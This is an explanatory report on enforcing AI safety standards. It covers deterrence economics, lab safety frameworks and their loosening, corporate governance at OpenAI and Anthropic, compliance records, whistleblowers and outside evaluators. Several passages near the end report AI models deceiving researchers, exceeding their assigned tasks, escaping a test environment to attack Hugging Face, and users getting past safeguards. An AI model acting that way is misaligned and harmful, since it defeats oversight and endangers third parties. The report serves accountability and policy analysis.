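# Enforcing AI safety standards in government projects, consortia and private labs

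## What does it take to enforce a safety rule on an AI developer?

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their time. Many researchers and officials worry that these systems could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, so companies and governments have written safety standards. A safety standard is a requirement for how a developer builds, tests, secures or releases a system, and it may be part of a company's own policy, a contract or a law. Enforcing a standard means finding breaches, ruling on them, and correcting or punishing them.

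The same standard can be easy to enforce on one kind of developer and nearly impossible to enforce on another, so it helps to start with who the developer might be.

### Three ways to organise development

The arrangements differ in who decides when development starts and stops, and in who holds the finished model. In a private lab, one company does both, within the law. In a government-run project, one government does both, even if contractors build the model. This definition follows *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, a forecasting study that counts a project as government-led only if the government decides whether and when to start or stop development and also acquires the model, to deploy as it sees fit.

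That test is demanding, and the study describes two imagined cases that fail it. In the first, the White House receives a daily report on a company's training run (the long computation that produces a model) and could halt the run but never does, and the company deploys the model itself. In the second, the government plays no part in training, but a law requires the company to share a copy of any model with certain characteristics, such as military importance. The lab remains private in both cases. In the first case, though, the White House has the power to stop, meaning recognised authority to halt a training run, an internal use or a release. That power may matter more for enforcement than how the project is labelled.

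The third arrangement, the consortium, comes in two forms. In an industry consortium, competing companies set or police common rules together, while each normally keeps its own models. An intergovernmental project belongs to several governments, which oversee it jointly under a treaty or similar agreement. The forecasting study also describes a "government-led consortium", in which the US government coordinates several labs in one centralised project, but under the two-question test this counts as a government-run project. So do the study's other four variants: a single contractor, a government laboratory, a company that the state nationalises midway, and a company that the state compels by law.

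Real organisations mix these types. The US Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, but a private partner operates it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a messier case from 2026, when the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of a powerful Anthropic model, over a reported way around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had apparently raised the alarm. During the restriction, Anthropic still owned the model but could not decide alone who used it. In China, the article argues, the state steers private labs through model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power, and has little need to seize them. The article concludes that, in general, authority over release now matters more than ownership. That seems right for the question of who can stop a dangerous release, though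 ownership still determines who pays when something goes wrong.

Frontier AI development is now overwhelmingly private. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry and one to academia. The data come from Epoch AI, which selects notable models by hand, so the figures are not a complete count, and "notable" is a wider class than "frontier". Even so, the imbalance is large enough to affect the evidence on enforcement. Private labs have a record that people can inspect, but most of the evidence for a government-run or intergovernmental project has to come from other dangerous industries.

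### Five steps from a rule to a consequence

A simple safety rule might bar a developer from releasing a model until the model has passed a dangerous-capability test, which checks whether it could give serious help with a cyberattack, for example. Five things have to be in place before this rule constrains anyone.

1. **A rule clear enough to break.** Someone must specify which test, on which version of the model, with what score as a pass, and whether use by the developer's own staff counts as release. If the text only asks for "appropriate testing", no outsider could ever show a breach.
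2. **Detection.** Someone must learn that the developer skipped the test or ran it badly. A user of the finished model cannot tell, and developers disclose less than they used to. Stanford HAI counted 80 notable models in 2025 that came without their training code, and several of the most resource-intensive systems came without even a parameter count, the usual measure of a model's size.
3. **An independent decision.** Someone with no stake in the release must judge whether a breach occurred. Independence can wear away without any change in the law. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff of the US government's AI testing centre, formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office.
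4. **The power to stop.** Someone must be able to hold the release back, and in time. Once outsiders have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall every copy.
5. **A penalty or correction.** The developer must lose something, or repair something, as a result. That could mean a fine, a dismissal, a withdrawn product, or simply running the test after all.

Who would carry out each step depends on the arrangement, and the table lists the likely candidates. The entries for government-run and intergovernmental projects are projections from how such bodies usually work.

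| Step | Private lab | Government-run project | Industry consortium | Intergovernmental project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the rule | The company, or a legislature | The agency in charge, or the legislature | Member companies together | Member governments, by treaty |
| Find the breach | Safety staff, outside evaluators, a regulator | The agency's safety office, an inspector general, legislators with clearance | Consortium auditors, rival members | Joint inspectors, member states |
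| Decide on it | The board, a regulator, a court | Another agency, or a court that accepts the case | A panel of members or an arbitrator | A governing council or tribunal |
| Stop the release | The chief executive or board; a regulator or court where the law allows | The project's head, and above that person the head of government | Usually only the member itself, unless a contract gives the consortium more | The council, if no member can block it or leave with a copy |
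| Impose the consequence | Regulators, courts, customers, investors | Superiors, the legislature through the budget, eventually voters | Members, by expulsion or a claim under contract | Member governments, by cutting off funds or access |

Internal oversight comes from within the developer, for example from a board, a safety committee, an audit team or a channel for staff concerns. External oversight comes from people the developer does not manage, such as evaluators, auditors, regulators and courts. Insiders see more and see it earlier, and they can sometimes halt a release the same day, but their careers may depend on the executive they would have to overrule. Outsiders are freer to object but usually know less. The distinction is less clear in government projects, where an inspector from another department is outside the project but may answer to the same president.

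A current American scheme combines internal and external checks. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, and have set January dates for control standards and internal board reviews. These measures could improve detection considerably. But the accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so it gives nobody a new legal power to block a release or collect a fine.

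The example rule separates three things that people often confuse: how strict a rule is, how well it is enforced, and whether the outcome is safe. A government could set a demanding pass mark that developers ignore. If it required only that developers publish their test results, they could all comply and one could still release a dangerous model that had scored badly. Even a strict, perfectly enforced rule fails to protect anyone if the test misses the danger, and a lab that skips the test may release something harmless by luck. So a long rulebook is no evidence that enforcement works, and a year without accidents is only weak evidence.

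### When breaking the rule pays

The standard economic account of deterrence goes back to a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the article, assumed that people break a law when they expect to do better by it than by spending their time and resources on something else. For an offender who is indifferent to risk, this comes down to a simple comparison. A breach pays when

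*g* > *p* × *f*

where *g* is the gain from the breach, *p* the chance of getting caught and *f* the penalty.

Suppose a lab could earn an extra $400 million by skipping a required capability test and releasing a model two months early. (All figures here are invented.) The chance that a regulator catches it is 20%, and the fine is $1 billion. The expected penalty is 0.2 × $1 billion, or $200 million, so the lab can expect to gain $200 million by breaking the rule. To make the breach unprofitable, the regulator could raise the fine above $2 billion or the chance of detection above 40%.

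Mistakes by the enforcer weaken deterrence. The survey *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) adds to the calculation the chance *a* of wrongly clearing a guilty party that has come under scrutiny and the chance *c* of wrongly condemning an innocent one. The breach then pays when *g* > (1 − *a* − *c*) × *p* × *f*. Wrongful findings of guilt matter because a lab that may be fined anyway has less reason to comply. Suppose the regulator has raised detection to 50%, for an expected penalty of $500 million, which is enough to deter. If its auditors clear 20% of the guilty and condemn 10% of the innocent, the deterrent drops to $350 million and skipping the test pays again. An unreliable capability test could weaken deterrence in this way even if the regulator is honest.

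If the chance of detection is fixed, the textbook fine is the harm divided by that chance, which makes the expected fine equal to the harm. If skipping the test causes $3 billion of expected harm and the regulator catches one breach in five, the fine should be $15 billion. Becker also concluded that when offenders are neutral or averse to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few very heavily, because inspectors cost money while a fine only moves money from one party to another.

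This approach may not suit AI labs. A lab's leaders act on the odds they perceive, which may be wrong, and they may also care about their reputation or about doing the right thing. Polinsky and Shavell accept that social norms can replace some formal enforcement, but say that large private gains often outweigh those norms. The more serious problem is that the approach requires penalties with no practical upper limit.

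### Where the arithmetic fails

Becker argued that society cannot rely on fines alone when the harm exceeds what the offender has, and he counted crimes such as murder, for which perhaps no sum of money could compensate, as one example. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, a fine collected two years later cannot undo the deaths. The fine could only have helped by deterring the lab beforehand, and it would not have deterred a lab that misjudged the danger or thought it would never get caught.

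Raising a penalty also adds no deterrence once it exceeds what the offender can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a party with $30,000 that treats a liability of $100,000 as it would treat one of $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it cannot lose more than it has. In the invented example above, a lab able to pay only $5 billion would treat the $15 billion fine as $5 billion. With a 20% chance of detection, its expected penalty is $1 billion, against $3 billion of harm. Shavell found that compulsory insurance corrects this only to the extent that insurers can check how careful the customer is, and that where they cannot, cover may make the customer less careful.

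Two other repairs look more promising for AI. One is to punish the dangerous act without waiting for the harm, as the release rule does: a lab that skips the test is in breach, whatever the model later does. Since the expected harm from an act is smaller than the actual harm in the bad case, a smaller fine is enough, and the lab is more likely to be able to pay it. The other is to take away the offender's ability to cause harm, which economists call incapacitation, as when drivers lose their licences or businesses lose the right to operate in a market. Polinsky and Shavell note that the right size of such a sanction, unlike that of a fine meant to deter, does not depend on the odds of catching the offender. That is a good reason to treat the power to stop as a separate step from penalties.

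The formula is least reliable when the offender is the state. A fine on a government agency comes out of public funds, not from the officials who decided to break the rule. Those officials respond to superiors, legislators and voters, and it is uncertain whether a loss to the agency's budget would hurt them politically.

Often a fine is not available. In 1986 the state of Ohio sued the US Department of Energy over pollution from its uranium-processing plant at Fernald. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the federal government could not be fined for past breaches of the water-pollution and hazardous-waste laws, because Congress had not waived its sovereign immunity, the government's protection from suits it has not consented to, for such fines. May (1993), in *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio*, describes the state's six-year struggle to get the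 site cleaned up. Congress later allowed such fines against federal sites under the hazardous-waste law.

The Court left "coercive" fines available. A judge imposes these to make an agency obey an order, and the department conceded that it was liable for them. Ohio had argued that federal polluters would never comply unless they could be punished for past violations. Justice Souter answered that coercive fines can cost an agency just as much once they start to accrue, and he doubted that an agency would defy an injunction backed by them. That is a fair answer for a plant that is still polluting, since a judge can correct its future conduct. It works poorly for the release rule, because a single release can be the entire breach and a court order a week later can change little.

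## Do private labs keep to their own safety rules?

Private labs write most of their own safety rules. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require large developers to publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them, but the lab still chooses most of the content. It also runs the tests, judges the results and decides whether to release the model. In most other dangerous industries, a regulator would share this work.

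### From a dangerous capability to a safeguard

A framework begins with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

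Staff then test new models against the threshold. They might ask a model biology questions, or run a laboratory trial to see how much it helps novices. If the model has crossed the threshold, or nobody can rule that out, the company applies the safeguards for that level. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones), grants exemptions only to trusted users, pays outsiders who find ways past the classifiers, and tightens security around the model's weights. Someone senior then decides whether the safeguards are enough.

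The other leading labs use the same basic design. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. According to The Decoder, the framework has established tests for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It also includes early-warning tests that a model triggers at a lower level of capability, to give the company time to prepare before the model reaches the threshold.

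Management usually makes the final decision. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of the safety policy) decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report after that decision. Their approval is required only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose much of the same danger anyway. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and management accepts or rejects the advice. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal governance councils.

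An executive who wants to release a borderline model rarely needs a formal exception, because the word "adequate" in the rules leaves so much room for judgement. Labs can also amend their rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto.

Testing is the weakest part of the design. Anthropic (2026) conceded that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies might settle the question, but more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

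The threshold for automated AI research is even harder to apply. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so a field that normally improved ninefold a year would have to improve 81-fold. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that it had been hard to make precise. An outsider would struggle to show that the company had crossed the threshold and ignored it.

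### How the promises have loosened

Anthropic made an unusually strong promise in its first framework, from September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Later versions kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but allowed some flexibility. Under the May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if Anthropic could not implement the required protections at once, it had to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels.

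In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unilateral commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It said that the ambiguous tests made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, that the political climate in Washington had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company. It cited a study by the research institute RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need government help. Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace of development.

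That last argument has some force, since a pause by one lab does not remove the danger from the others. But the original promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold when keeping it became difficult. Anthropic changed the text before that happened, and acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors. If it has a model past the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong safety case. It also promises to delay if all its rivals at that level have strong protections and its own are worse. In a close race against at least one careless rival, which seems the most likely case, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

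Smaller amendments have weakened some rules and strengthened others. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its stronger set of protections for the first time and narrowed their scope, so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company said that the relevant dangers came mainly from users getting past the filters, and that few employees could manage such a theft. In April 2026, the trust gained the right to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July, the company stopped promising the fully unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance and instead guaranteed it to at least 200 of them, citing secrecy and its own growth.

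OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Until then, Fortune (2025) reported, the company had said it would not release any model above "medium risk". The new version allowed OpenAI to release a high-capability model once its safeguards were good enough, and to relax its requirements if a rival had already released a similarly dangerous system. OpenAI said that if it relaxed them, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It also stopped testing for the risk of mass persuasion under the framework and moved that problem to its usage rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for safeguards.

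Since February 2025, Google DeepMind's framework has included a similar caveat that the company's adherence may depend on whether other developers adopt comparable protocols. In the same month, Google removed a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in a global competition for AI.

Companies now keep these documents alongside others written to satisfy the law. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to cover its legal duties in California and the EU, while its Preparedness Framework still includes practices that go further than the law. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document. This separation makes legal sense for the companies, but it probably means that nobody outside can punish a lab for abandoning its more ambitious promises, unless a court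 finds that it misled customers or investors.

### Who can overrule a chief executive?

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board had the legal power to dismiss him without shareholders' consent, but it could not enforce the decision because the people and money the company needed could go elsewhere.

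In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, attached conditions before they let the change go ahead. According to the Delaware attorney general's statement:

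- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the company's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
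- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

This is probably the clearest power anyone at a leading lab has to stop a release independently of the chief executive. But its use depends on a few part-time directors who get most of their information from the company. When OpenAI restructured, the foundation and the company had nearly the same directors, including Altman. The conditions could also weaken. One person Fortune (2026) interviewed would not be surprised if OpenAI, finding that its structure got in the way of a share sale, asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

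Anthropic set up a trust as a check on the company. The trust gives a group of experts the power, over time, to elect a majority of the board, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance post by the lawyers who helped design the trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

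In practice, the trust was slow to get its majority on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted seven board seats in early October 2026. The trust had four to fill, but one was vacant. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, so the trust's directors could not have outvoted him at that time without support from one of the other two.

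Investors could also get around the trust. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of them could terminate the arrangement. As loops pointed out, the company's certificate of incorporation contained no such provision, so it was presumably in the trust agreement, which is not public. Outsiders therefore could not check how many votes termination required.

Anthropic's share sale of November 2026 rearranged these powers. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus from October, sets out who votes on what. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of stock, of which the public could buy one.

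| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the board |
| F | A company organised by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of all votes on general matters, including the other directors |
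| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

The trust keeps its majority on the board, and a board majority can normally dismiss a chief executive. The founders gain a guaranteed majority of every ordinary shareholder vote. An outside investor who bought all the other voting shares would have 49.9% and could not elect a director against the founders' wishes. This protects the company from shareholders who want faster or slower releases. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), suppliers invested large sums around the time of the offering, including about $10 billion from Google and $1 billion from the chip company Broadcom. Any influence they have over safety decisions is more likely to come through their supply contracts than through votes.

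Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as they stay, and the trust to take real control once enough of them have left. He also thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. The directors it had chosen by October lend some support to this view. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell was a finance chief at Microsoft and a White House official, and Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. They have managed large organisations, but none made a career in AI research. It is hard to know how they would act in a dispute over a release, because no such dispute has become public.

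Google DeepMind has no equivalent of the trust or the foundation. It belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes, and its safety councils answer to ordinary corporate management.

### The record of compliance

The widest check on whether companies keep their promises covers the commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company hires outsiders to attack its models in search of flaws. They scored all 16 signatories on documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

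The average score was 53.3%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 points. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, then Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%, while Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two different averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the main text. Only the 17% figure can be right, because the other five companies each missed at least one of the three indicators, which limits the average to about 21%.

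A company could score zero without breaking its promise, because Wang and colleagues gave a point only if they found public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. Some companies may protect their weights well but prefer not to describe how. The researchers defend the rule by arguing that public promises call for public evidence, and that it let each company control its own score by choosing what to disclose. They left out leaks and press reports for the same reason.

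The rule could also give companies higher scores than they deserved. Several earned full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound although they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of some abuse material. So the 53% measures how much compliance the companies documented, and the true rate could be higher or lower. The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because it has no record of what the companies would have done without them.

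In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in one area the tests were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. The company judged that these lapses had posed little risk to safety. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work, and removed the fixed margin because nobody could yet measure it reliably. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list of lapses, which outsiders could hardly have compiled, but no one outside the company had to agree with its judgment or approve the rule changes.

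Outsiders can see when a lab publishes a safety report late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, labelled as experimental, and published the first safety document for it about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it had honoured its commitments. Elon Musk's company xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework by about three months. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and people familiar with it told reporters that month that it had never come close to receiving that share.

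The best evidence that private labs do keep to their own safety rules is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it was withholding the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters quoted Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, as saying the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

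OpenAI gave up a planned October launch of a model that it expected to be a major improvement in working without human help. The decision shows that a private lab can find a problem in its own tests and stop a release without a regulator forcing it to. Still, the circumstances made this decision easier than some future ones will be. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, so it had new products to sell, and the withheld model's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its permissions is also a poor product. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that behaved well for them, but could help a few people build a weapon.

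Anthropic has shown other signs of restraint. It applied its stronger protections in 2025 although it was unsure that its models had crossed the threshold, and in November 2026 it postponed a training run, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The overall record suggests that labs often follow their frameworks when the burden is moderate but tend to revise rules that become inconvenient. They seem to rarely break a rule outright while it is in force, though outsiders would probably not hear of it unless an employee told them.

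### Employees as enforcers

Employees can see problems that outside critics cannot, such as skipped tests, ignored warnings and results that never reached the board. They also have leverage, because labs compete hard for a small number of researchers. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used that leverage to bring back the chief executive whom the board had removed.

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that for several years departing OpenAI staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. For some, that equity was most of their wealth. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and expected to forfeit shares worth more than a million dollars. Altman said that he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company released former employees from the clause. In the following months, current and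 former staff of several labs published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public, and whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged them from contacting regulators.

Anthropic's current policy has more detailed protections. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously and choose between recipients, at least one of whom does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, the recipients must include a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, and the company promises not to retaliate. Its agreements must not stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public or disclosing that a non-disparagement clause exists. In early 2026 Anthropic expanded its reporting channels and gave staff a way to ask informally about a possible breach. But the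 company itself still investigates complaints and decides on remedies.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

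The act's main protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a falsified test may have to rely on general employment law. That law mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, so it may not cover reports that a lab broke a voluntary promise, which is often legal. The act also does not protect employees who go to a newspaper. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill with wider protection for AI workers. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and staff can report anonymously to the European Commission's AI Office online.

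## What power do outside evaluators and auditors have?

An outside evaluator or auditor can hold four separate powers over a lab: to access its internal documents, data and staff; to run experiments on the model itself, ideally before release; to publish the results, including any that embarrass the lab; and to stop the lab from proceeding.

Suppose a lab skips a dangerous-capability test that its own rules require. An outside evaluator who can only test the model might find the danger but would not learn that the lab skipped the test. One with access to the lab's records could discover the breach and, if allowed to publish, tell customers and legislators. The release would still go ahead unless somebody had the power to stop it.

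### What outsiders can do today

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. Outside assessors with this kind of continuing access inside a lab are called embedded evaluators. The six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

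In November, OpenAI similarly announced agreements with four embedded assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication. This is weaker than a right to impose a delay, but an assessor that hopes to keep its access has a reason to agree.

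Before these agreements, outsiders mostly tested models and saw little else of the company. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams examined areas such as offensive hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI said that outside assessors, including the US and UK government institutes, had received both early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates.

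The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. An executive order in June set up a framework for the government to vet the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary (Newsday, 2026), and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In September a coalition was still asking the president to make the framework public (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Outsiders can hardly judge whether a review was thorough if they do not know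 what it was supposed to include.

| Outsider | See | Test | Publish | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access to internal tools and data | Yes | Yes; Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto | No |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Within an agreed scope | Within an agreed scope | Yes; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | No |
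| CAISI (US) | Models before release, if the developer agrees | Yes, mainly for national security risks | Unclear | No |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Models before release, if the developer agrees | Yes | It publishes some of its findings | No |
| Auditor under the White House Accord | Not specified | Not specified | Reports to a committee of the company's board | No |

Every entry in the last column is "No", and the entries in the other columns depend on the lab's consent. California has passed a law on audit standards, but the agreements in the table are voluntary.

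### What METR could tell the public

METR's work at Anthropic is the best available test of embedded evaluation. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much faster Anthropic's research had become. The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

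METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

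These numbers matter for enforcement because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. METR's estimate does not prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because the estimate is uncertain and "well-specified tasks" is a narrower measure than the one in the policy. But it is close enough that a sceptical regulator would want to ask whether Anthropic had crossed it. No regulator has that role, and Anthropic's management decides whether the threshold has been met.

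METR could also compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it told the public. In August, the company's public report said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", a criticism no outsider could have made from the public report alone.

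Readers still had to take much of the assessment on trust because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since details of computing power and training could help competitors or attackers. But a company with the right to redact can withhold most of the evidence readers would need to check the conclusion.

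Even so, the October terms look better than those of METR's earlier work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating labs shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each lab, and the labs then approved which non-public information it could disclose. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a Risk Report and drew on the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. Being inside the company should also help METR discover things it would not have known to ask about.

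A case at OpenAI suggests why access to company records could matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that The New York Times later reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack. The evidence included company emails, which a tester given only a copy of the model would not have seen.

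### The White House Accord

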